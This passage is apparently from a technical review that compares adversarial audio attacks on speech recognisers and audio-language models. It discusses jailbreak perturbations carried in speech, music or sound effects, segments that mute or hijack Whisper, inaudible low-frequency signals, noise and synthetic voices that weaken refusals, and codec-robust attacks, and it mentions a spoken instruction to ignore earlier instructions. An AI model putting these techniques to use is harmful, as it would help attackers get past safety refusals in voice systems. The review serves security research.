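Duan and colleagues also compare "carriers", but they use the word for the sound an attacker adds. Their recordings were all speech, and the attack aimed to make a speaker-recognition model mistake one person's voice for another's. Their results therefore concern kinds of perturbation, not the kinds of benign audio compared here.

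They computed 480 attacked clips of each kind on substitute models and tested them on four others. A clip counted as a match if both models chose the same wrong speaker:

| Change to the speech | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Computed noise | 10–14% |
| Changed pitch or rhythm | 15–22% |
| Everyday sounds | 23–27% |

The everyday sounds included wind, engines, pets, whistling and musical instruments. Duan and colleagues pooled them, so the result does not show whether music works better than wind.

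The students who rated similarity in this study also scored everyday sounds highest overall. Their ratings of noisy clips improved steadily as the noise got quieter. For everyday sounds, the ratings did not closely follow the strength of the added sound, and some clips with stronger added sound scored better than clips with weaker added sound. The students were judging only how alike the speakers were, which makes this less surprising.

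Duan and colleagues also used different methods to make the perturbations, fitting the noise to a substitute model with gradients but creating the everyday sounds by trying different mixtures of existing recordings. A perturbation fitted closely to one model often works poorly on others, so the everyday sounds may have done better as much because of the method as because of the sounds themselves. The experiment suggests that adding an everyday sound to a speech carrier can help an attacker, but it doesn't show whether using that sound as the carrier would work better.

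### Jailbreaks with benign carriers

*AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), by a different group from the one behind AudioHijack, makes a much larger comparison. It attacks eight audio-language models that take continuous input, using ordinary speech, sound effects and music without lyrics as benign carriers. It also tests recordings of the harmful request itself, at normal and double speed.

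In one task, the attacker controls the whole audio input and wants the model to answer a harmful request. A benign carrier does not contain that request, so the perturbation has to make the model answer it anyway. Chen and colleagues used 50 requests, ran each attacked clip ten times, and used a classifier to judge the answers. They left out requests that succeeded without an attack.

On Qwen2-Audio, 67.5% of attack trials succeeded when the benign carrier was speech, 88.2% when it was music and 94.4% when it was a sound effect. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in ten runs, a more lenient measure, was also lowest for speech, at 75% compared with 96% for both music and sound effects.

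Most of that disadvantage disappeared when Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the full collection of 520 requests. The table gives the success rate per trial in both tests:

| Model | Speech, 50 | Sound effects, 50 | Music, 50 | Speech, 520 | Sound effects, 520 | Music, 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 72.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 72.5% | 86.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 67.5% | 94.4% | 88.2% | 80.7% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
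| Mini-Omni | 44.6% | 57.8% | 46.5% | 42.4% | 46.9% | 44.9% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 51.0% | 49.2% | 44.3% | 40.4% | 43.3% | 46.2% |
| SALMONN | 85.4% | 84.1% | 92.4% | 70.6% | 70.2% | 77.0% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 58.0% | 58.0% | 64.0% | 55.6% | 56.5% | 54.1% |
| BLSP | 77.8% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 77.3% |
| LLaSM | 62.5% | 81.6% | 82.0% | 86.2% | 84.9% | 86.7% |
| Average | 64.9% | 75.9% | 74.2% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 68.7% |

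The gap between speech and music on Qwen2-Audio shrank from 21 points to 6. Speech reached 93.3% on the at-least-once measure, the same as sound effects and just below music at 94.7%.

Chen and colleagues call the two sets of results generally similar and conclude that the 50 requests are representative. That conclusion is reasonable for judging whether the attack works at all, but not for comparing carriers, because nine of the 24 success rates changed by more than 10 percentage points. On LLaSM, the success rate with speech rose from 62.5% to 86.2%. The differences between carriers in the smaller test were often no larger than these shifts.

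The smaller test also used different numbers of requests for different carriers, so the results for speech and music do not come from exactly the same set. The 75% for speech on Qwen2-Audio cannot come from 50 requests, since three quarters of 50 is not a whole number. The rule for leaving out requests may explain the difference.

In each test, music did better than speech on seven of the eight models. The exception was Mini-Omni2 in the 50-request test and LLaMA-Omni in the 520-request test. If the carriers were equally good and the models independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Two of the models belong to the Qwen family and two to the Mini-Omni family, so they are not fully independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. Music's average advantage in the larger test was 3.5 points.

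When the carrier was an undisguised recording of the harmful request, the attack success rate averaged 71.0% in the larger test. This was only 2 to 6 percentage points higher than with the benign carriers. The difference understates the benefit of having the request in the carrier, because the test excluded requests that worked without an attack. Even so, the perturbation must have caused most of the successes.

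### An attack with practically no size limit

The perturbation could have such a large effect because the only effective requirement was that the result be a valid sound file. Digital audio samples in this study range from −1 to 1, and the budget for these attacks was ε = 1, which is large enough for the perturbation to replace the carrier altogether.

The success rates therefore measure how often attacks succeed when they start from speech, music or sound effects, not how well each carrier hides the change to the sound. Chen and colleagues wanted to hide the harmful intent rather than that change. Their computation did not use masking, which they list as a possible future improvement.

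This also weakens the comparison between carriers. The choice of carrier matters little to an attacker who can overwrite any of them, so differences should be smaller than under a strict limit. A strict limit could also change how the carriers rank. For example, a limit based on the masking threshold would allow a larger perturbation in dense music than in speech with pauses.

### A target that every carrier can reach

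In the second task, a user asks an ordinary question and the attacker then plays a sound intended to make the model begin its answer with one fixed sentence, a rude refusal. Chen and colleagues tested this on 50 everyday questions, again computing each perturbation for a single case and with no limit on its amplitude.

Seven of the eight models produced the target sentence, a refusal, in 100% of trials with every kind of carrier. On LLaSM, the rate was 89% with benign speech, 88% with sound effects and 86% with music. The refusal was easier to elicit than a harmful answer because the attacker needed only one known sentence, and safety training does little to prevent a model from refusing.

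When attacks on two carriers both succeed 100% of the time, the success rate does not show which carrier is better, because an attack that barely works gets the same score as one that works by a wide margin.

Chen and colleagues' tests of defences on Qwen2-Audio exposed some of those hidden differences. One defence, Self-Reminder, surrounds the user's input with text telling the model to respond responsibly. The other, in-context defence, gives it examples of harmful questions followed by refusals. The first three columns of percentages are for harmful answers and the last three for the fixed sentence:

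| Carrier | Harmful answer, no defence | With reminder | With examples | Fixed sentence, no defence | With reminder | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign speech | 67.5% | 42.5% | 47.5% | 100% | 24.4% | 8.6% |
| Sound effects | 94.4% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 100% | 49.7% | 28.7% |
| Music | 88.2% | 63.0% | 63.2% | 100% | 39.1% | 22.9% |
| Spoken harmful request or instruction | 83.6% | 54.8% | 56.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

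On the fixed-sentence task, the three benign carriers no longer look equal, with sound effects holding up best and speech worst. On the harmful-answer task, music was well ahead and sound effects came last.

The spoken instruction to ignore earlier instructions and say the fixed sentence was unaffected. Chen and colleagues explain that Qwen2-Audio did not treat it as irresponsible, and that the examples of harmful questions did not cover it. A benign carrier contains no spoken instruction, so the model can follow only the perturbation.

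That explains why the spoken instruction survived, but not why the perturbations failed. If a reminder to be responsible gave Qwen2-Audio no reason to withhold the sentence, the choice of carrier should not have mattered. A simpler possibility is that the researchers computed each perturbation for one particular input, so any extra text would have disturbed it. Adding neutral text of the same length would test this. Without that control, the drop may reflect fragile perturbations rather than effective defences.

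### What thirty listeners heard

Chen and colleagues asked 30 people whether clips from the harmful-answer task contained an instruction and, if so, whether it was harmful. Each person heard three clips of each type. Silent clips served as an attention check.

Benign carriers hid the attacker's purpose well from listeners. When the carrier was music or a sound effect, listeners heard no instruction in 90% of judgements. When it was benign speech, they heard a harmless instruction in 73%. By comparison, they heard a harmful instruction in 83% of judgements when the attacked recording was the harmful request itself, and in 77% when that request was unaltered.

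The test did not ask about noise, so a listener who heard traffic under a loud hiss could correctly answer that there was no instruction. The comparison also did not include unaltered music or sound effects, which would have shown whether the remaining 10% of answers came from the perturbation or from guessing.

The answers put a rough upper bound on the perturbations' strength. Most people still understood the harmful request after the attack, so the perturbation had not drowned out the words in those clips, although the perturbation budget would have allowed it.

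Chen and colleagues also compared Whisper's transcripts of the clips with the words of the harmful request. The transcripts matched closely when the carrier was the spoken request and poorly when it was benign. A poor match is almost guaranteed for benign carriers, because nobody in those recordings says the words of the request.

### Differences that survive the confounds

The studies differ too much for anyone to pool their success rates, but side by side they show where the evidence is thin:

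| Study | Sounds compared | System attacked | Limit on the perturbation | Attack result | Audibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Speech, classical music | DeepSpeech | Smallest change found | Exact transcripts from both | Peak at −31 dB for speech and −20 dB for music; no listening test |
| Yuan and colleagues | Four genres of song | Kaldi | Cap on each sample | Every word recognised | 15% (soft) to 28% (rock) noticed something |
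| Schönherr and colleagues | Speech, music | Kaldi | Masking threshold plus a margin | Speech: 98 of 100 with a 40 dB margin; music: 91 of 100 with none | Usually rated below the original |
| Guo and colleagues | Conversation, simple music, dense music | Kaldi and commercial recognisers | – | Simple music easiest, conversation hardest | – |
| Duan and colleagues | Noise, altered voice and everyday sound, all applied to speech | Speaker recognisers | Same nominal limit for noise and everyday sound | 10–14%, 15–22% and 23–27% carried over to other models | Everyday sound rated best |
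| Chen and colleagues, harmful answers | Speech, sound effects, music | Eight audio-language models | Practically none | 65%, 69% and 69% on average (520 requests) | 90% of judgements: no instruction in music or sound effects; noise not asked about |
| Chen and colleagues, fixed sentence | Speech, sound effects, music | Eight audio-language models | None | 98–99% on average with each | – |
| AudioHijack | Speech, everyday sound, music | Thirteen audio-language models | Short filters | No rate for each carrier | Signal-to-noise ratios of 29.3, 28.6 and 30.1 dB |

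Other studies use several carriers but do not vary them independently of the task. Roh and colleagues' attack through an audio codec used speech for some targets and music for others. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* uses three phrases, all of them speech.

Carrier length alone could account for the gap between speech and the other carriers in AudioJailbreak, because its algorithm picks a random recording of the chosen kind and does not equalise duration. In AudioHijack, lengthening speech carriers from 7.5 to 10 seconds raised the lowest rate of intended behaviour by 12 points, whereas music's average advantage in AudioJailbreak was 3.5 points. The two attacks work differently, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, but it suggests that a modest difference in length could produce a gap of that size.

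Loudness is a more serious problem for the 2018 comparison. If Carlini and Wagner's music had nearly 5 dB more average power than their speech at the same peak, as AudioHijack's clips seemed to, a perturbation with the same relative peak would have been weaker relative to the music's average power. That difference could account for almost half of their 11 dB gap. Loudness should matter much less in AudioJailbreak, since the perturbation could be as loud as necessary.

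Carlini and Wagner found speech easier to attack, while later results tend to favour music, probably because the attacks had different targets. Carlini and Wagner sought the smallest perturbation that would turn one sentence into another, and the original sentence supplied sounds they could reuse. When the goal is to make a model answer a harmful request, the carrier's words do not help and may suggest a different answer. The studies also used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

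Speech, music and everyday sounds can all carry a successful attack when the limit is loose. This is the best-supported result, and it holds across eight models and both of AudioJailbreak's targets. For harmful answers, success depends much more on the model than on the carrier. In the larger test, the average success rate across the three benign carriers ranged from 43% on Mini-Omni2 to 86% on LLaSM, while carriers differed by at most 14 points on any one model.

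Music plausibly has a small advantage over speech on audio-language models. The advantage appeared on most models in both AudioJailbreak tests and agrees with Guo and colleagues' observation, but it is not yet established because length has not been controlled for. Music and sound effects show no consistent difference in success. They averaged 68.7% and 68.6% respectively over 520 requests, and with the defences in place, which of them did better on Qwen2-Audio depended on the target.

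The argument that music is the better carrier for hiding attacks rests on masking calculations and small listening tests. AudioJailbreak adds little support, because its listeners judged music and sound effects equally free of instructions and did not report how noisy either sounded.

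## Silence, noise and sounds that need no perturbation

None of the comparisons in the previous section used pure silence or steady noise as a carrier. Noise hides far more from a listener than silence, which hides almost nothing. Both also complicate the experiments because they, like other ordinary sounds, can change a model's answers without any perturbation.

### An empty carrier

In digital silence every sample of the carrier x is zero, so the attacked sound x + δ is just δ, and the carrier determines only its length. Even a quiet perturbation should have an effect, because no words or notes compete with it inside the model. But a listener also hears the perturbation on its own, and the hearing threshold at 1 kHz is only 3.4 dB. Xu and colleagues computed a spoken command starting from silence, then added music to disguise it. Like instrumental music, silence also gives the attacker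 no speech sounds to reuse.

Chen and colleagues point out a related limit in AudioJailbreak. One universal perturbation can produce a different answer for each carrier when the carriers contain different spoken requests, but only one fixed answer when they contain rain or birdsong, because those sounds don't specify a request. The same should hold for silence.

### Short segments before speech

The short segments that attackers put before speech work under similar conditions, because no other sound plays underneath them.

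In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second audio segment for each of eight Whisper models. Each segment pushed Whisper to begin its transcript with the marker that normally ends one, leaving the transcript empty. The segments muted 97.8% to 99.7% of new audiobook recordings, depending on the model. A random segment had no effect, so the success came from the computed pattern rather than from simply adding a segment.

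The segments failed mostly on long recordings. For one medium-sized model, the recordings that were not muted normally produced 43 words of transcript, compared with 17 for the muted ones, though the attack still cut the 43 words to 25. The same model's segment muted only 10.5% of French recordings when Whisper was translating them into English, but both the language and the task had changed.

Raina and colleagues call the segments imperceptible because they are short and quieter than speech, but also expect them to sound like static. They limited each sample's amplitude to 0.02 of full scale. If a full-scale tone plays at 96 dB, a tone at that limit plays at 62 dB, nearly 59 dB above the threshold of hearing at 1 kHz. The speech that follows barely masks the segment. Most listeners would probably hear a brief hiss, which they might attribute to a poor connection.

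Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, used the same method to change the model's task. Whisper can transcribe speech or translate it into English, depending on a setting that the attacker cannot reach. Their segments made it translate when the setting was "transcribe". For French recordings, the results were:

| Segment | Limit on each sample | Average probability that the output was English |
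|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| 0.64 seconds | 0.02 | 42.9% |
| 0.64 seconds | 0.2 | 62.4% |
| 5.12 seconds | 2.0 | 98.2% |

On the usual scale, where samples run from −1 to 1, a limit of 2.0 has no effect. The strongest segment was also eight times as long as the others, so the table does not show whether length or loudness mattered more in the last step.

On any one recording, the attack either worked almost completely or did almost nothing, so here too success depended on the speech that followed the segment. For German and Russian speech, the strongest attack also produced output that was about 95% English, but those translations were clearly worse than Whisper's normal ones.

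Ma and colleagues brought both attacks to audio-language models in 2025. Besides silencing Qwen2-Audio, they made it transcribe English speech that it had been instructed to translate into French. Limiting the segments' amplitude reduced success only slightly. Ma and colleagues argue that listeners effectively cannot detect the segments because they are quiet and resemble random noise. People can still hear noise when nothing masks it, though the resemblance may make a segment unremarkable.

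### Noise as a carrier

Steady noise, such as rain or a fan, masks a perturbation well and makes few listeners suspicious. The closest published test is in AudioJailbreak, which took its sound effects from a collection of everyday scenes and gives rain as an example. Its perturbation had practically no size limit, so the results do not show how well an attack works when the noise has to hide it.

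Noise also damages the model's input, which matters if the model has to understand speech in the same recording. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, measured the damage on six audio-language models. (This is a different group from the one that attacked speech tokenizers.) The models answered questions about speech, music and everyday sounds, and named the emotion in a speaker's voice. Average accuracy across the six was:

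| Added sound | Questions about audio | Emotion in speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 36.3% |
| Random noise | 58.8% | 10.7% |
| Recordings of natural, mechanical and human noise | 58.9% | 9.9% |
| Segment computed to mute Whisper | 68.9% | 28.5% |
| Low-frequency signal | 57.6% | 7.7% |

Ordinary noise did more harm than a sound computed to disable a different model. An attacker who only wants to cause errors may therefore need no perturbation, but one who wants a particular answer has to make the perturbation work despite the damage the noise does.

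### Sound too low to hear

Zhang and colleagues mainly study the case in the last row of the table. Their signal lies between 5 and 20 Hz, at or below the lower limit of human hearing. Even at 20 Hz, the formula for the threshold of hearing gives 83 dB, so a strong sound in this range can go unheard in a silent room, with no carrier to hide it.

The researchers designed one waveform in advance with the help of a single model, without fitting it to individual recordings or to the other five models. They used it unchanged on every recording and all six models. It lowered accuracy but did not make the models give an answer chosen by the attacker.

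StepAudio2 Mini's score for identifying emotions fell the most, from 75% to 8%. Random noise lowered the same score to 12%. Each test had only 100 examples, so the four-point difference could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their signal does not always beat audible noise. The more important result is that an inaudible signal did about as much harm.

The evidence that people cannot hear the signal is fairly good. In 112 sets of ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, listeners rated its audibility 1.33 on average, compared with 1.17 for clean audio and at least 3.75 for every other method. However, many headphones and loudspeakers reproduce little sound below 20 Hz, so the low ratings may partly reflect the listeners' equipment.

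The same weakness could limit the attack. Zhang and colleagues simulated what a microphone would receive instead of playing the signal through a real loudspeaker. They cite measurements showing that small loudspeakers and phone microphones respond somewhat at these frequencies. This makes the attack possible, but the measurements do not show how strong the signal would be when it reached the microphone.

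They also tested a defence that looks for unusual low-frequency energy and asks the user to repeat the recording. It raised average accuracy from 28.5% to 46.1% when the second recording was clean.

### Irrelevant audio and text reasoning

Sound can affect a model's answers even when the question is in writing and has nothing to do with the audio. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, gave six models written questions on arithmetic, science and general knowledge. They added five seconds of silence, five seconds of quiet random noise, or a clip of everyday sound or music. Results for two of the models were:

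| Model and subject | Added audio | Accuracy | Answers that switched between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, arithmetic | None | 79.2% | – |
| | Silence | 79.2% | 10.2% |
| | Noise | 78.6% | 9.6% |
| | Everyday sound or music | 77.9% | 10.0% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, science | None | 78.8% | – |
| | Silence | 76.3% | 15.7% |
| | Noise | 74.4% | 16.6% |
| | Everyday sound or music | 75.4% | 16.2% |

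Silence did not change the Qwen model's accuracy, but about 5% of its answers went from wrong to right and another 5% from right to wrong. Both models always output the most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain the changes.

Li and colleagues found that only 5.7% of the Qwen model's arithmetic answers differed between silence and noise. The presence of audio affected this model more than whether the audio was silence or noise. Longer clips and louder noise affected answers more, and larger models were less affected than smaller ones of the same design.

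It is less clear how much of this is specific to sound, because small changes to a written prompt can also change a model's answers. A trial with irrelevant text of similar length would have shown how the effects of text and sound compare.

Telling the models to focus on useful information did not reliably help. Taking a majority vote over eight answers reliably helped, cutting the Qwen model's switches under silence from 10.2% to 4.3%, but it required eight times as much generation.

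### Silence and noise beside a harmful request

The same instability affects refusals. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) gave four open models 350 harmful questions as text, either alone or with 2 to 14 seconds of audio (silence or one of two kinds of random noise). They asked each question five times and counted a success if at least one answer was harmful.

For Qwen-Audio, the success rate shifted by up to 32.58 percentage points from the text-only rate of 19.7%. The largest shift must be an increase, because the rate could not have fallen by more than 19.7 points, so in the worst case about half of the questions drew a harmful answer. None of these sounds had been computed to influence the model.

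Silence markedly affected the two Qwen models but had little effect on the two SALMONN models. Random noise clearly affected all four.

The 32.58-point change is the largest among many combinations of model, sound and length, so a typical change was smaller. One kind of noise was also unrealistic. Yang and colleagues drew its samples from a standard normal distribution, which puts about 32% of them outside the −1 to 1 range of an ordinary recording.

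Noise has a different role when the harmful question itself is spoken. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, added crowd, machine and white noise to 2,497 openly harmful spoken questions (262 for GPT-4o-Audio). The table shows the success rate for the original speech and the change in percentage points with each noise:

| Model | Speech alone | Crowd | Machine | White noise |
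|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5% | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | −6.5 | −5.5 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | −7.7 | −6.1 | −4.6 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | +16.1 | +20.3 | +7.0 |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | +27.6 | +28.6 | +22.3 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | +4.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | −1.6 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | +1.9 | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |

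With nearly 2,500 questions, changes of more than about three points are unlikely to be due to chance. The increase for GPT-4o-Audio is only two answers.

The large increases all occurred on the two SALMONN models. Across the other seven, each kind of noise lowered attack success by one or two points on average. Noise can weaken a refusal, but it can also make the question harder to understand, and a model that doesn't understand the question cannot give a harmful answer. Yang and colleagues gave the question as text, so noise could not obscure it.

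Other simple edits also had large effects on SALMONN. Doubling the volume for emphasis raised success on the 7B model by 14.4 points. If an attacker adds a perturbation to a loud or noisy version of a request, much of the effect could therefore come from the volume or noise.

### Benign speech that weakens refusals

In *Acoustic Interference* (ICML 2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned this effect into an attack. The harmful request is a written jailbreak, and the audio is a short, harmless sentence in a synthetic voice. The researchers generated thousands of voices, ranked a representative selection by how often each voice weakened refusals, and reused the same clips for every request and model.

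On one set of jailbreak texts, success rose by 20 to 59 percentage points across ten models. On Gemini-3-Pro, it rose from 34.5% to 93.1%. Some of that increase comes from the procedure. The attack first tries the text alone several times and adds audio only if those attempts fail, trying up to 30 clips in turn. A success at either stage counts.

Repeated attempts can greatly increase the success rate even if the audio has no effect. If each new attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 30 would succeed 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79). A fair baseline would give the written request 30 more attempts without audio, but Wang and colleagues do not report one.

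They do report a test with ordinary synthetic speech, which separates the effect of the special voices from the effect of adding speech at all:

| Input | Qwen2.5-Omni | GPT-4o-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 51.0% | 56.1% |
| Text and ordinary synthetic speech | 85.2% | 71.1% |
| Text and the lowest-ranked voices | 98.0% | 67.5% |
| Text and the highest-ranked voices | 100% | 75.6% |

Ordinary speech, together with any extra attempts it involved, accounts for about 70% of the increase on Qwen2.5-Omni and 77% on GPT-4o-Audio. The choice of voice explains at most the rest. On GPT-4o-Audio, the lowest-ranked voices did worse than ordinary speech.

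The result for GPT-4o-Audio is weak in other ways. Two independent classifiers measured an increase of about 5 points instead of 19.5. Ten volunteers rated how far the answers fulfilled the harmful request, and their average was nearly the same with audio (6.86 out of 10) as without it (6.78). For Qwen2.5-Omni, the volunteers' average rose from 5.43 without audio to 8.63 with it, so the effect there looks much better supported.

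Wang and colleagues also report that the strongest jailbreak texts became less effective when the speech was added, while the weak and medium ones became more effective. They had sorted the 64 texts by their scores in five text-only trials. Some of this change would happen without any audio, because texts that score highest over five trials have partly been lucky and tend to do worse when retested, while those that score lowest have partly been unlucky and tend to do better.

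Measurements inside the model are better evidence of a real effect because they do not depend on repeated attempts. On average, the benign speech reduced the model's initial preference for words that begin a refusal. Replacing the internal activations with those from a text-only run restored that preference.

### Why the unaltered carrier needs its own trial

If ordinary sounds can shift refusals this much, an experiment that compares an attacked clip with no audio at all measures the carrier and the perturbation together. Let S be the success rate for a given input. The effect of the perturbation is then:

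effect of δ = S(x + δ) − S(x)

The effect of the carrier is S(x) minus the success rate without audio. The following numbers are invented to show how much the distinction can matter. Suppose researchers send a model 200 written harmful requests under four conditions, once with rain as the carrier and once with speech:

| Invented success rates | Rain | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 20% | 20% |
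| Request and unaltered carrier | 45% | 25% |
| Request, carrier and random noise as strong as the perturbation | 50% | 30% |
| Request, carrier and perturbation | 60% | 55% |

Compared with the second condition, the perturbation added 15 points to the unaltered rain and 30 to the unaltered speech, so speech is the better carrier for it. Rain still gives the highest success rate because the rain itself weakened the refusals. Researchers who ran only the first and last conditions would report that the perturbation added 40 points with rain and 35 with speech, and would wrongly conclude that rain is the better carrier for it.

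The third condition separates the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of adding any noise. In this example, the computed perturbation did 10 points better than random noise when the carrier was rain and 25 points better when it was speech.

The conditions should also use the same requests, number of attempts and judge. Excluding requests that succeed as text alone is not enough, because some of the others may succeed when accompanied by any sound.

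Several studies ran at least part of this comparison:

| Study | Trial without the attack | Trial with ordinary or random sound |
|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | Speech alone: never muted | Random segment: no effect |
| Raina and Gales | Speech alone: no English output | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Speech alone | – |
| Kang and colleagues (AdvWave) | Spoken request alone: 2% to 52% success | – |
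| Zhang and colleagues | Recordings alone | Ordinary noise: nearly as harmful as the low-frequency signal |
| Wang and colleagues | Text alone, with fewer attempts | Ordinary synthetic speech: most of the increase |

Yang, Cheng, Li and their colleagues added no perturbation, so their results show what an unaltered-carrier control can pick up.

Testing the unaltered carrier as a control matters less when the carrier is unlikely to produce the result by itself. Unaltered music will not make a recogniser write the attacker's exact sentence. In AudioJailbreak's harmful-answer task, no text supplies the request, so a model given only the music has nothing harmful to answer. The control matters most when the request reaches the model separately, or when models sometimes produce the target behaviour anyway. For example, two of AudioHijack's targets are refusing to help and saying that the audio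 is empty, and a model might do either when given an unaltered recording of rain.

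## Whether the hidden signal survives compression, playback and detection

An attacked recording rarely reaches a model exactly as the attacker saved it. Messaging apps and streaming services compress it, and if someone plays it aloud, the loudspeaker, room and microphone change it again. Compression is a particular problem for perturbations that rely on masking, because they are designed to be inaudible and formats such as MP3 save space by discarding what listeners cannot hear.

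### What a codec discards

A lossy codec splits each short stretch of sound into frequency bands and rounds the values in every band. Coarser rounding takes fewer bits and adds more noise. Roughly:

bits per value ≈ (L − N) / 6

L is the level of the sound in the band and N is the level of the rounding noise, both in decibels. If L is below N, the band gets no bits and the decoder plays nothing there. The codec is designed to keep N at or just below the masking threshold.

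In the earlier example of steady noise at 57 dB in one band, the masking threshold was 53 dB. The codec needs less than one bit per value there, and a perturbation just under the threshold is no stronger than the codec's rounding noise. In another example, the carrier was at 20 dB in a band where a neighbouring tone raised the threshold to 30 dB. A hidden perturbation could change the model's input most in such a band, but the codec allocates no bits to the band and discards everything in it, including a perturbation a few decibels below the threshold.

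Part of the perturbation survives rounding in the bands the codec keeps. A perturbation 10 dB weaker than the rounding noise is about 0.09 of a rounding step. It shifts about one in eleven rounded values by a whole step and leaves the rest unchanged. At higher bitrates the codec rounds more finely than masking requires, so more of the perturbation survives.

Even simple processing broke some early attacks. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) lowered the sampling rate of altered songs from CommanderSong, rounded their samples or smoothed them. Kaldi then recognised the hidden command in only 4% to 8% of cases, down from 100%.

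The researchers next attacked speech carriers while taking the processing into account, and 90% to 100% of these attacks succeeded. But these perturbations had 3 to 20 times the amplitude of the original ones, so the added robustness came with a louder change to the audio.

### An attack designed for compression

In May 2026, Roh and colleagues presented CodecAttack, which looks for changes that a codec will keep. It encodes the carrier with EnCodec, a neural codec, alters the compressed code within a limit, and decodes it back into sound. The computation also includes Opus, a format common in internet calls and voice messages, at several bitrates. The researchers then tested the clips with Opus and with MP3 and AAC, which the computation had not included.

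The attacks targeted the audio-language models Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. The carriers were the banking requests, interview answers and music described earlier, and the music included jazz and classical pieces. An attack succeeded only if the exact target text appeared in the model's answer.

To find out whether altering the code mattered, Roh and colleagues compared CodecAttack with an attack that altered the waveform directly. Both took Opus into account and had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 6 dB. The success rates below are for Qwen2-Audio with banking speech:

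| Opus bitrate (kbit/s) | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodecAttack | 10% | 44% | 50% | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Waveform attack | 2% | 18% | 16% | 24% | 26% | 26% |

Roh and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from where each attack makes its changes. CodecAttack clearly did better, but the table is weaker evidence about compression than it appears. The waveform attack did about as badly at 192 kbit/s as at 64, even though Opus removes little at the higher bitrate. It may have been weak even without compression, but the comparison doesn't include its success rate on uncompressed audio, which would settle this.

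The spectra partly explain the gap in success between CodecAttack and the waveform attack. EnCodec's decoder builds sound mainly from frequencies below 4 kHz, so even random changes to its code end up mostly there. CodecAttack placed 88% of its energy in that range, compared with 70% for the waveform attack. Opus at 16 kbit/s preserved both perturbations fairly well below 400 Hz and poorly above 4 kHz. That helps CodecAttack, but the waveform attack also put most of its energy below 4 kHz, so the difference in placement seems too small to explain the whole gap.

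Attacks survived low-bitrate compression much more often when the computation that produced them included compression. In one test with music carriers, attacks computed without compression always worked on the uncompressed file but never after Opus compression at 32 kbit/s or below. When compression was included, 60% still worked at 32 kbit/s.

### Speech and music after compression

With Opus at 64 kbit/s or more and with MP3 at 128 kbit/s, CodecAttack kept most of its success with both English speech and music. AAC separated them more. The table shows success before and after AAC compression at 128 kbit/s:

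| Carrier and target | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English banking speech, false authorisation | 88% → 2% | 82% → 66% | 44% → 0% |
| English interview, favourable verdict | 92% → 8% | 84% → 76% | 36% → 0% |
| Mandarin interview, favourable verdict | 29% → 21% | 21% → 21% | 21% → 8% |
| Music, "made by a human" | 98% → 85% | 95% → 65% | 98% → 65% |
| Music, "no copyright match" | 100% → 89% | 100% → 84% | 100% → 78% |

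The music attacks had an easier task because their targets were single short clauses, while the banking targets included PINs, in which one wrong character counts as failure. It is therefore fairer to compare the share of success each attack kept than the final success rates. On Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, the music attacks kept at least two thirds of their success, while the English speech attacks lost nearly all of theirs.

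Two results do not fit a simple rule that attacks hidden in music survive compression better than those hidden in speech. On Qwen2.5-Omni, attacks hidden in English interviews kept a larger share of their success after compression than attacks hidden in either set of music. On Qwen2-Audio, attacks hidden in Mandarin interviews, also speech, kept most of their success. The test included only 24 Mandarin clips, 7 of which worked before compression.

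Results were also mixed under Opus compression at 16 kbit/s. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the attack success rate fell to about half its uncompressed level with English speech as the carrier, and to about a quarter with music. On Qwen2-Audio, attacks carried by music kept more of their success than those carried by English speech.

Roh and colleagues attribute the AAC result to masking. They found that perturbations on music had 1.4 times as much of their energy below 400 Hz, and they argue that music's bass raises the masking threshold in that range, so AAC preserves perturbations beneath that threshold. But a codec normally rounds more coarsely where the threshold is higher, which should make a hidden perturbation less likely to survive.

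A simpler explanation is that the perturbations on music were not hidden. Their average signal-to-noise ratios were 4 and 0 dB for the two music tasks, compared with 6 and 7 dB for English speech. At 0 dB the perturbations are as strong as the music, so a codec has to keep them for the result to sound the same. A test with equally strong perturbations would show how much the carrier itself contributes.

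### The audible cost

Success after compression rose with the size of the perturbation, and sound quality fell. For the banking carriers, with success averaged over the three models:

| Perturbation | Signal-to-noise ratio | PESQ | Uncompressed | Opus, 64 kbit/s | Opus, 16 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8.5 dB | 2.6 | 31% | 27% | 2% |
| Medium | 6.1 dB | 1.7 | 71% | 65% | 16% |
| Large | 3.7 dB | 1.3 | 83% | 78% | 27% |

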